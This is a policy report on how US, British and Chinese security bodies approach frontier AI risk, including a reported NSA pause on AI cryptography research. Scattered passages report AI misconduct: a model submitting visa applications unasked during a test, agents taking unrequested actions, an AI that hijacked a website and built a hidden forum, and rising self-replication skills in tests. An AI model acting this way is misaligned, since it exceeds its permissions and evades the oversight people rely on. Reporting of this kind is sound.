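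The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the report would also determine the federal government's responsibilities. It will cover how officials handle companies' disclosures of security breaches, and recommendations will follow on how agencies can respond better with their existing powers. The limit to existing powers matters for anyone hoping for a pause, because no agency has a clear power to order one.

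### What the Force has done so far

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) counted the 120 days from that meeting, which puts the deadline at about 12 February 2027. According to a White House account that Stan cited, nobody discussed new laws or rules.

Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) reported that the members divided their work among three committees, with Michael in charge of reporting and response, Kupor of critical infrastructure, and Ferguson of law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a separate group on carrying out the September accord. The Labor Department will receive reports about the effects on workers and the economy.

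Sacks is leading a study of risk in which the president's science advisers will examine cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, then biosecurity and other research with both peaceful and military uses, and finally "model control and accountability". The last topic could include loss of control, but it could also mean little more than good record-keeping. Leaders of such studies rarely distrust the case for slowing down so openly. If Sacks still found a serious danger, officials who share his views would have difficulty ignoring it.

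Michael's committee may have the most practical effect. He has to develop a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). The Force's first case involved an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. That week, Stan reported, the Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, weak fixes or attempts to avoid responsibility.

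Early warnings would be valuable to a government that might have to decide whether to slow AI down, since officials now depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them. But Michael is an awkward person to receive such warnings from Anthropic, because his March memorandum treated the company as hostile and helped to justify shutting it out of Pentagon business. A company is less likely to admit a fault quickly if it expects the official it tells to use the admission against it.

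Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that publicly promised an audit and never held one. Neither agency would have an obvious reason to act against a company that kept its promises but trained a more dangerous model.

On 3 December the Force's leaders met representatives of the six companies and agreed deadlines for the accord's four goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted a report that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The companies have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) added that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January. The deadlines make it easier to check whether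 a company has kept its commitments, but the companies will choose their own auditors and are due to hire them before finishing the standards. Financial auditors also work for the companies they examine, but they have had many decades to agree on what sound accounts look like.

### Why Trump chose an intelligence chief

Clayton was an unusual choice because he was still new to his main job. The Senate confirmed him as DNI only in late July. Curi reported that he was expected to bring cohesion to the Force, as he does with the many intelligence agencies. Much of a DNI's work is coordinating organisations that guard their independence, but two months in the post is a short record for judging whether he can do the same for the Force.

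VandeHei inferred that the reason was the NSA's hidden work on frontier models. This is plausible, since the DNI can read what the agency learns about them. But in his published statement, Trump referred to American leadership and people's lives, not the NSA.

Clayton's earlier career may explain the choice better than his current office. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and was later the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. In between, according to ODNI, his own office, he chaired the board of Apollo Global Management, a large investment firm whose chief executive called him "an incredible stabilizing force". The administration's approach relies on auditors, company boards and the fear of securities lawsuits. Few people in government understand how these work as well as Clayton does, so he could have been an obvious candidate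 even without a job in intelligence.

Still, the office he holds will affect what the Force does. An intelligence chief is likely to pay attention to foreign theft, hacking and Chinese progress, because his agencies collect information on them every day. He can also bring in classified evidence that a commerce secretary might struggle to obtain. But outsiders may see less of the reasoning. They still can't read the White House's testing framework, and a task force under the DNI has even more reasons to keep its evidence secret.

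The force is unlikely to recommend a slowdown. Clayton rejected the idea on television four days before Trump appointed him, and the charter warns against overregulation. New legislation also looks unlikely. Kupor told Curi that the worst approach would be to regulate as if knowledge about AI will stand still, because the rules could have unintended consequences. He suggested that the government might instead divide AI regulation among existing agencies.

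The appointment also creates a conflict for the intelligence agencies. If Trump ever considered an agreement with China, he would ask them whether China was likely to comply and whether they could detect cheating. Their director would be the man who had called a slowdown a bad strategy and was responsible for the policy of staying ahead. Analysts could still answer honestly, but they would know which answer he had defended in public.

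If Clayton's agencies found evidence that American companies were losing control of their models, and he changed his mind, he would be a far more persuasive advocate of restraint than Amodei, because it would be hard to accuse him of neglecting China or protecting a company's market share. For a similar reason, Melvin Laird's support made it easier for Nixon to overrule the Joint Chiefs on biological weapons. But Laird had asked for the review that led Nixon to end the programme, while Clayton began his own review by ruling out the equivalent conclusion.

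### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have been considering stronger measures than the Force. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Transformer, a news site about AI policy, compared three proposals, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

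| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Power to block a model | Yes, but without binding federal safety standards | Yes, and developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Yes, with government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Power to slow development | Only through its effect on blocked models | Indirect, because a release must wait for approval | Direct, because the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

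Whether the government must approve a model or step in to block it matters most when the regulator is slow or short of staff. Under Schiff's bill, an unfinished review would keep an advanced model off the market. Trahan's bill seems to require the government to step in, in which case a company could release its model while officials were still deciding. Delays are a realistic concern because CAISI, the department's existing testing center, is small and poorly funded. Understaffing could make Schiff's bill more restrictive than its supporters intend and Trahan's less so.

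Without binding standards, a developer under Trahan's bill may not know in advance what would lead the government to block its model, and officials may find it harder to defend a decision in court. But officials could respond to a new danger without first rewriting a rule, which would partly answer Kupor's complaint that fixed legislation quickly becomes obsolete.

Approval before release would still leave a company free to train a stronger model and use it internally. Only the SAFE AI Act comes close to what Amodei proposed. Its limits on the growth of capabilities would apply to every company, so they could assure each one that its rivals were slowing down too. The evaluators inside the companies could also see models that nobody planned to release, which the NSA's voluntary scheme cannot reliably reach. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models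 against third parties, giving them a financial reason to be careful even where the regulator had set no limit.

Such a limit would be hard to write because officials would have to choose a measure of capability, and a company could progress slowly on that measure while improving quickly at something else. Most of the draft's provisions would also take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028, a long wait if the executives are right about how soon AI could begin to improve itself. An American limit would not by itself address Clayton's objection, since Chinese companies would not have to obey it.

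All three proposals also conflict with the administration's March 2026 recommendation that Congress not create any new federal body to make rules for AI, as reported in ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026). Trump could change his mind, as he did about testing, but for now such a bill would probably need enough votes to override his veto.

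### Who could order a pause

No published law or order lets an American security body order a pause in AI development. The DNI directs intelligence agencies and has no power over what private companies train. The Super Intelligence Force can study the question, coordinate agencies and make recommendations to Trump. Companies take part in the NSA's vetting voluntarily, as Newsday reported when Trump signed the June order. Hegseth can refuse to buy a company's product and may be able to compel it to supply one, but neither amounts to stopping its research.

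The administration has not asked Congress to fill the gap. In March, it recommended in *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2026) that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand frontier models and plan for any concerns, partly by consulting developers. This would make the agencies better advisers but would not give them power to stop anything.

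In June, Commerce, a civilian department, used export controls against two Anthropic models. This was the closest thing to a compulsory halt so far, but Anthropic could still train other models. The three bills would also leave the power to block models with Commerce. A security agency must therefore persuade a company to stop a line of research, as the NSA tried to do with cryptography that autumn.

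## The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

In the autumn of 2026, according to several news reports, the NSA asked leading AI companies to stop using their models to look for weaknesses in encryption. No other American security agency is reported to have asked AI laboratories to halt a line of research. Neither the NSA nor the companies have confirmed the request, and much of the public information about it comes from unnamed sources.

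### What public-key encryption protects

A traditional cipher works only if both sides already hold the same secret key, so it can't help a shopper who has never dealt with the shop before. Public-key encryption, which two Stanford researchers described in 1976, gives the shop a published key that anyone can use to scramble a message and a private key that is needed to unscramble it. The cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) explains in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* that the padlock in a web browser shows users that their device is setting up a secure connection. Related mathematics produces digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, approved a payment or issued a software update.

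In RSA, one of the most widely used systems, the public key contains the product of two large primes. Anyone who finds the two primes can work out the private key. Multiplying 101 by 113 to get 11,413 is easy, but finding the two primes from 11,413 takes some trial and error, and the difference in difficulty grows enormously as the numbers get larger. The product in RSA-2048, the usual version, has 617 digits.

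Nobody has proved that this problem is hard. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, calls the mathematical assumptions behind public-key encryption shaky. Cryptographers trust them because decades of attempts to find a shortcut have failed. American standards rate breaking RSA-2048 as about as hard as breaking a cipher with 2¹¹² possible keys, far too many for any computer to try. A shortcut that halved the exponent would leave the equivalent of 2⁵⁶ keys, and in 1998 a campaign group built a machine for less than $250,000 that could search that many in a few days. A single mathematical idea could therefore make it practical to break RSA-2048, which no realistic increase in computing power would do.

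A flaw in the mathematics is harder to fix than a flaw in one program, because it affects every program that relies on that mathematics, and replacing the method takes years. Spies can also record encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the code. Since 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published standards for "post-quantum" encryption, which uses different mathematics. NIST meant it to withstand quantum computers, experimental machines that could one day find the primes quickly, but it could also protect against a shortcut that an AI model finds in the older systems.

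### From private warnings to public ones

In July, Anthropic had published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described how its researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and to improve an attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used conventional cipher. Neither result endangered a system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), pointed out that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code, which recovers keys from a weaker version of the scheme within hours. Subtler results, like the one on AES, have to be checked by experts, so an agency that hears of one may not know at first how worried to be.

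Private talks between the companies and the government also began in the summer, according to VandeHei. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials therefore had to decide whether to let the companies try.

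The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic in the preceding weeks to pause their cryptography research, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The agency asked them to confine any further research to a small, dedicated team that would coordinate closely with it, so the request fell short of a complete stop.

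*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, added Google to the list. Two unnamed people said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. Google's research had nearly stopped in November, and one of the two said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. A day earlier, VandeHei had written that it was unclear whether every company had complied. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, reportedly told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". He may have been passing on the NSA's request or acting on his own judgment.

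On 30 November Anthropic published four papers about a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. The attack would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. Anthropic may have finished the work before the reported pause, so the papers don't disprove that the pause happened. They show that the company was still free to publish some cryptography. By then people online were speculating that AI had broken RSA or was about to solve P versus NP, a problem with large implications for encryption.

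The NSA issued its public warning on 2 December, sooner than even the companies had expected. In the main passages, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the agency told those who own, run or supply national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and that these, together with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat". The agency also urged operators to build systems that can change algorithms easily, as Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. National security systems already faced a deadline of 1 January.

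On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said jointly that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile this with the NSA's own notice. The two statements could both be true, because a method that nobody can use yet does not threaten this week's bank transfers but is a serious danger to a diplomatic cable that must stay secret for twenty years and that a foreign service may already have recorded.

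Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cloudflare, backed the call to upgrade and were working to help other organisations do so, according to Chan (2026) in *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems as cybersecurity fears*. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, said officials had briefed the company on "something" and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common method, was affected. However, two people familiar with the findings told the Financial Times that RSA-2048 remained secure. The public had urgent advice but few facts to judge it by, and the price of bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures, fell steeply.

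### The joint statement and the denial

Anthropic and OpenAI tried to calm people with a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses had always existed, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had promptly told the government and consulted it about "what to disclose and when". Both companies had planned to replace their own encryption in several years' time, but now aimed to do so in the first half of 2027.

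They neither announced nor denied a pause. They said they test their models' code-breaking ability before release because early discovery gives defenders time to act. But they also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Safeguards on internal models would also restrict the company's own researchers. This is the closest either company has come to confirming on the record that it had limited the research.

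In his own statement the same day, Clayton, the intelligence chief who also leads the Super Intelligence Force, said that cooperation between the companies and the government was essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). He called on the companies to act responsibly but did not mention a pause. An unnamed American official said more bluntly, "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food."

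By 7 December, the sources in Geo News' story said the NSA was considering measures stricter than a request: security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, limits on what commercial users could do, and a rule that the agency see significant findings first. It had shown the proposals to the companies. Reuters could not establish whether the government meant them as formal requirements, or who would enforce them.

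On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett. That doesn't settle whether it asked for the pause. Code-breaking is a small part of AI research, so an agency could ask three companies to stop that work and still sincerely say it was not slowing AI.

| Claim | Standing on 8 December 2026 | Who supports or disputes it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Confirmed | Anthropic and OpenAI in their joint statement; the NSA acknowledged the disclosures |
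| The NSA asked companies to pause and to confine the work to a small team | Reported, not confirmed | Unnamed people; the NSA pushed back on the reports |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused | Reported, not confirmed | Unnamed people in Geo News; VandeHei was unsure that all had |
| The NSA may require clearances and a first look at findings | Reported, not confirmed | Two unnamed people |
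| The NSA is slowing AI | Denied | The NSA, as Barrett reported |

Sam Altman came close to confirming that the government wanted control over AI cryptography work. *Altman says US government will set rules for AI cryptography work* (Ingham, 2026) quotes him as saying on a podcast that officials would "set the plan and the rules of engagement" for cryptography, and that the decision was rightly theirs. He did not say in those remarks that the NSA had asked OpenAI to stop anything.

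### Why the NSA might want a pause

According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. The companies are responsible for their own security, and a mathematical method may fit into a few pages, so the NSA cannot be sure that a company's secrets will stay inside the company. The risk of theft is therefore a better reason to stop the research than to keep its results secret, because nobody can steal a method that hasn't been worked out.

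The agency also has reason to want delay because foreign services have already collected years of encrypted messages. Moving to new encryption protects only what people send afterwards, and the collected messages stay secret only until someone can break the old method. Even a short delay may help, since some military plans and negotiating positions lose their value within months.

The NSA also breaks codes, so a secret weakness in a cipher that foreign governments still use would be extremely valuable to it. A right to see such findings first would give it time to exploit them. Faisal relays the Times's report that the agency had spent recent months running its own AI-driven tests of cryptographic standards and had not shared the results. If so, it was continuing a version of the work it wanted companies to stop.

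The agency has pursued both interests at the same time before. In the 1970s it helped strengthen an American encryption standard against a form of attack that academic researchers did not yet know about, but it also persuaded IBM, the designer, to accept a shorter key. The key had 56 bits, and in 1998 the campaigners' machine could search all 2⁵⁶ possible values. American companies got a cipher that was hard to break mathematically, but that anyone with enough money for hardware would eventually be able to break by trying every key.

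The NSA's public behaviour in 2026 fits defence better than code-breaking. An agency that mainly wanted to exploit a weakness would have little reason to tell the world to abandon the affected systems, especially early, because Russia and China can follow the advice too. But the NSA hasn't said which systems are weak, and most organisations will take years to replace them, so it would still have plenty of time to use the discovery against targets that are slow to switch.

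### Goldwasser's objection

Shafi Goldwasser, a mathematician at MIT who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against slowing the research. In a December essay, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) welcomed closer cooperation between laboratories and security agencies. She accepted that researchers should be careful about disclosing an attack on a system in use, but she distinguished this from slowing discovery itself.

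Her first reason was that people trust an encryption system because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so less research would give people less reason to trust it. Her second was that nobody can assume mathematics will stay within one country or a few companies, so a pause by Americans would not stop an adversary from making the same discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

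Her first reason is particularly strong now, because the world is about to depend on new and less familiar mathematics. Green made a similar point in July, writing that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes than during the move from old systems to new ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's researchers, for example, found HAWK's weakness before anyone relied on it. If a pause also stopped companies from testing the post-quantum standards, governments could spend years moving to a system with a flaw that a model might have found beforehand. Green allowed for a much worse possibility, that AI would undermine all the hard problems that public-key encryption depends on, leaving nothing safe to move to. More research would at least give earlier warning of that.

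The widely shared argument about adversaries is weaker than it sounds. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." That may be true over several years, but the NSA may need only months. It matters a good deal whether a Chinese laboratory finds a method next spring or in three years, when many more systems will have changed. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months and that, by some estimates, China's models were only 90 days behind. On those figures the companies would soon lose their lead in this field, but a general estimate is weak evidence of how soon Chinese researchers would solve a particular mathematical problem, especially one they may not know is solvable.

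The NSA's warning that AI had found weaknesses in current encryption partly undermined the pause the agency had requested, because foreign laboratories also learned from it that there were weaknesses to find. The agency probably had no good alternative, because it could not persuade thousands of organisations to replace their encryption urgently without giving a reason.

Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts insisted research controls would harm national security. Clearances would be a particular problem for laboratories that employ many foreigners. A Reuters source said some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument approvingly in their joint statement, when both had reportedly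 stopped the research she wanted to continue.

### The academic cryptographers, 1977 to 1981

The NSA had tried to restrain civilian cryptographers once before, when public-key encryption was new. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, wrote to a professional society of engineers warning that its members might break arms export rules by publishing or presenting work on cryptography. The agency said he had acted on his own. Martin Hellman, one of the two Stanford researchers who had introduced public-key encryption, was due to attend a conference with his students that October. On a university lawyer's advice, he presented the students' papers himself, because the university could more easily defend a professor than a student.

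In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventors who had applied for patents on encryption devices. One of them was George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The orders forbade them to discuss their inventions. Both men went to the press, and officials withdrew the orders within months. Also in 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised that it was unconstitutional to use the export rules to control what private scientists published about cryptography.

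The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, then tried persuasion. He visited universities, gave interviews, which was very unusual for an NSA director, and argued that open publication could help foreign governments protect their messages. At first he wanted a law that would let the agency restrict some publications. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group that included academics and the NSA's chief lawyer. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial instead. Researchers would send papers to the NSA before publication, the agency would promptly explain any concerns, and authors could ignore its advice. Hellman supported the plan. Davida, the only member to dissent, argued that the restraints would damage research and weaken the protection of civilian data.

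The scheme gave the NSA early notice of some work and made relations with universities much less hostile. Some researchers sent in their papers, while others ignored the arrangement. The agency seldom asked for changes. The scheme did not keep the important ideas secret. Goldwasser published some of her best-known work in the 1980s, and by the mid-1990s ordinary web browsers used public-key encryption. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast encryption by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented in 1977. Someone passed a copy to an activist, who posted it on the internet.

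Inman feared that open research would make foreign communications harder to read, and it probably did. But it also produced the encryption that protects American banks and companies, and the NSA now wants them to upgrade that encryption. The agency could not have had all the benefits of a strong civilian field while keeping that field's ideas from everyone else.

The 2026 request went further than the NSA's 1981 scheme, in which the agency reviewed finished papers but left researchers free to choose their subjects. The new request was to pause the research itself. The agency also has far fewer people to persuade now. In 1981 any mathematician could do the work and decline to take part in the scheme, whereas the leading American models belong to a few companies that already deal with the government in many other ways. That makes a pause easier to arrange, until models of similar ability become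 widely available.

### How close this comes to a general pause

If the reports are accurate, several rival companies stopped a promising line of research within weeks because the NSA asked them to. In September, their leaders had each feared slowing down alone. The NSA could reduce that fear by asking all the companies at once, so that each knew its competitors had received the same request. This required no new law, although the export controls in June had given the companies reason to take an official request seriously.

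The companies gave up very little money, however. Nobody was going to sell a service that breaks bank encryption, and a company that developed one by accident could face enormous lawsuits. A general pause would stop the companies from training the models their revenue depends on. Anthropic went public in November, and its new investors would probably accept a halt to code-breaking much more readily than a halt to the next version of Claude.

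The reported pause also did not stop models from getting better at mathematics, which will probably make them better at breaking codes whether or not anyone trains them to do so. Altman expects many models around the world to become very good at mathematics and to find serious flaws in current systems. Companies can tell their researchers not to ask certain questions, but each new model would make the answers easier to find. A general pause would address that problem by stopping the improvement.

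The cryptography pause could also end at a natural point, when most important systems use sound new encryption. The old weaknesses will matter much less by then, and officials can measure progress towards that point. Campaigners who want a general pause until AI is safe have nothing comparable to NIST's standards, which were ready before the danger appeared. Governments would first need to agree on what counts as safe enough.

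Secrecy suits a halt in one narrow field because naming the problem may help a rival solve it, but it would be a serious defect in a general pause. A government that wanted China to stop too would have to show Chinese officials that American companies had stopped, and the public doesn't know whether the NSA can check even the three companies it reportedly asked. Officials designed the NSA arrangement partly to keep discoveries from China, which had no part in it.

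The agency's reasons don't apply easily to advanced AI either. It feared that a discovery would be misused, and it wanted a small team to continue the work under its supervision, which would not reassure anyone who fears loss of control over AI. The request is good evidence that American security officials will accept a halt when they can name the danger and a replacement is available, but weak evidence that they would support one without those conditions.

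The proposals for clearances would make the cryptography halt compulsory, as a general pause would be. But the government would need legal authority to compel a halt, which it does not need to request one. The Justice Department's 1978 advice concerned scientists publishing their ideas, and no court has decided whether the same protection covers a company that uses its own model to look for a flaw.

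## Security agencies and AI restriction in Britain and China

The NSA could ask OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop looking for weaknesses in encryption because all three are American companies. British officials have much less leverage because most of the leading models come from abroad, and even Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, belongs to an American company. China has its own developers and far stronger powers over them, but its security agencies publish very little about how they use those powers.

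### Britain's civilian testers

The British government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff answer to a civilian minister. The government said at the start that the institute would not be a regulator. It tests models, publishes research and advises ministers, but it cannot stop a company from releasing anything.

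Intelligence agencies have been involved in the institute from the beginning. The director of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, sat on the advisory board of the task force that became the institute, alongside a deputy national security adviser and academic AI researchers. When ministers changed the institute's name, they said it would draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps protect British networks. They said it would also assess risks with the defence ministry's research laboratory and study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Civilians therefore run the tests and can learn from the agencies how real attackers work. In the American arrangement, the NSA has a larger role than the civilian CAISI.

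The British institute also looks for signs that a model could escape human control, which the NSA's hacking benchmark does not measure directly. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 described tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, such as obtaining computing power. The best models' success rate rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. The tests used simplified settings, and having the skills does not mean that a model would use them unprompted. But *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the institute's testers have also caught AI agents taking actions that nobody had asked for.

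### How Britain lost its early access and got it back

The institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. Leading laboratories had generally agreed, but in early September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model, Mythos 5.1. This was the first time the institute had no part in testing an Anthropic model before release, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that British observers feared only Washington would review the most powerful models from then on.

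Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House's cyber office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the government to widen access. So Anthropic was probably going along with officials' wishes rather than avoiding an inspection, although the reports don't establish that the request came before its decision.

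A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received a model, and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier access, unless American testers had always finished first and no one in London had objected. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that by late September Anthropic had twice in a month declined to submit a model.

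Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, lobbied against the American policy. On 12 October he announced that the institute would keep its access to models before their release, and credited a recent summit King Charles had hosted for ministers and technology executives. He was "very confident" about testing the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement would last. He told Bloomberg that countries that rely on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

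Britain's position matters to anyone who wants a pause, because an agreement between governments would need testers that more than one side trusted. The institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, and it has no code-breaking mission. But a request from one White House office was apparently enough to shut it out for several weeks. The institute would be hard to present as an independent check on American companies while Washington could do that again.

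### What the British intelligence chiefs have said

Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in his annual speech on threats in October 2025 that MI5 had to consider future risks from autonomous AI systems that might "evade human oversight and control". He called himself a technology optimist and said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". He said that AI might never mean any harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore the harm it could do.

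This was unusual for the head of a security service to say, because MI5 normally looks for people with hostile intentions. McCallum was accepting that his officers might have to deal with a threat that had no enemy behind it. He said MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute should all be thinking about it, but he did not say how likely it was or propose limiting what companies may develop.

Blaise Metreweli, the chief of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, was more concerned with who holds the technology. In her first public speech, in December 2025, she said that control over advanced technologies was passing from states to companies and sometimes to individuals. She said the great challenge of the century was not simply who had the most powerful tools but "who guides them with the greatest wisdom". A campaigner for restraint could quote that, and so could a minister who wanted Britain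 to build more AI of its own.

GCHQ's public warnings about AI have mostly concerned hacking and have often come through its National Cyber Security Centre. In May 2025 the centre forecast that AI would almost certainly make parts of cyber attacks more effective over the following two years.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, signed a stronger warning on 22 June 2026 with his counterparts from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The five countries share intelligence as the Five Eyes. In the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which the NSA published, the six signatories wrote that frontier models would probably exceed the industry's expectations and fundamentally change attack and defence. They put the timeline at months rather than years.

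Their advice was much more ordinary than the forecast. They told organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, control who can log in, and rehearse their response to a breach. They also urged defenders to use AI because attackers already do. They did not ask developers to delay models or governments to restrict them.

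Five of the six signatories work for agencies that also intercept communications and want good models for themselves. Ten days before the statement, American export controls had led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so the allies' cyber chiefs were recommending AI for defence when some of the best tools for it were unavailable. Restrictions on AI were a practical problem for them as well as a possible safeguard, which may help to explain why they didn't call for more.

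### Who decides in China

In China the Communist Party sets policy and the ministries carry it out. Xi Jinping leads the party and chairs its National Security Commission and the Central Military Commission, which commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA serves the party, so no Chinese defence minister has the independent influence that Pete Hegseth or Melvin Laird had in Washington.

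The Cyberspace Administration of China, a regulator that shares its staff with a Communist Party office, has the most visible power over AI. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of any chatbot that could influence public opinion, and register it, before releasing it to the public. They check the chatbot's answers against a list of 31 risks that starts with political content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. In practice, these chatbots need approval before release, a requirement that Donald Trump explicitly declined to create in his June order.

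The rules don't cover models that are never offered to the Chinese public, so the armed forces and intelligence services can develop any model they like without registering it. Seven government bodies, including the police ministry, issued the rules. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, was not one of them, so any say it has over particular models is informal or secret.

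The party also wants growth from AI. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) traced a cycle since 2017 in which Chinese leaders have broadly tightened control when they saw their technology and economy as strong, and loosened it when they feared falling behind. If that pattern holds, American pressure on China's chip supply would make Beijing less willing to accept new limits on AI.

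### The security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, China's Minister of State Security, listed six risks from AI development in the internet regulator's magazine on 13 September 2026, a day after Dario Amodei published his proposal for a slowdown. The financial news site JRJ summarised them in *AI Development Brings Six Major Risks and Challenges* (2026).

The first risk Chen listed was to political security. More than 500 million people in China used AI products by June, and he warned that hostile forces could use fake videos and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up opposition. The second was hacking, where he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new stage in which machines find flaws on an industrial scale and attack other machines. The third was foreign spies, along with careless users who feed sensitive data to foreign chatbots. The fourth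 was that countries with a lead in AI would use export controls to hold others back, and the fifth was the strain on law and public order.

Chen discussed war last, writing that whoever used algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely would hold the initiative on the battlefield. He cited the American and Israeli war with Iran.

Catherine Thorbecke observed in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that the article did not mention human extinction. The main danger it described was people using AI to tear society apart. Chen called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control the risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). But most of the risks he listed involved people misusing AI against China, and a state can respond to that by controlling its own internet and building better models.

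His ministry has, however, paid some attention to AI misbehaviour. That same week it released details of an incident in which AI had "hijacked" a website and secretly built an "underground forum", as China News Service reported in *AI "Hijacks" a Website and Secretly Builds an "Underground Forum"* (2026). Its decision to publicise the incident suggests that the counter-intelligence service sees the behaviour of AI agents as part of its work.

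### Military use and party control

Outsiders know little about which models the ministry and the armed forces can use. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, so a developer in Beijing would find it very hard to refuse the ministry the way Anthropic refused Hegseth. But the law doesn't show how anyone has used this power, or that Chen's officers see models before release.

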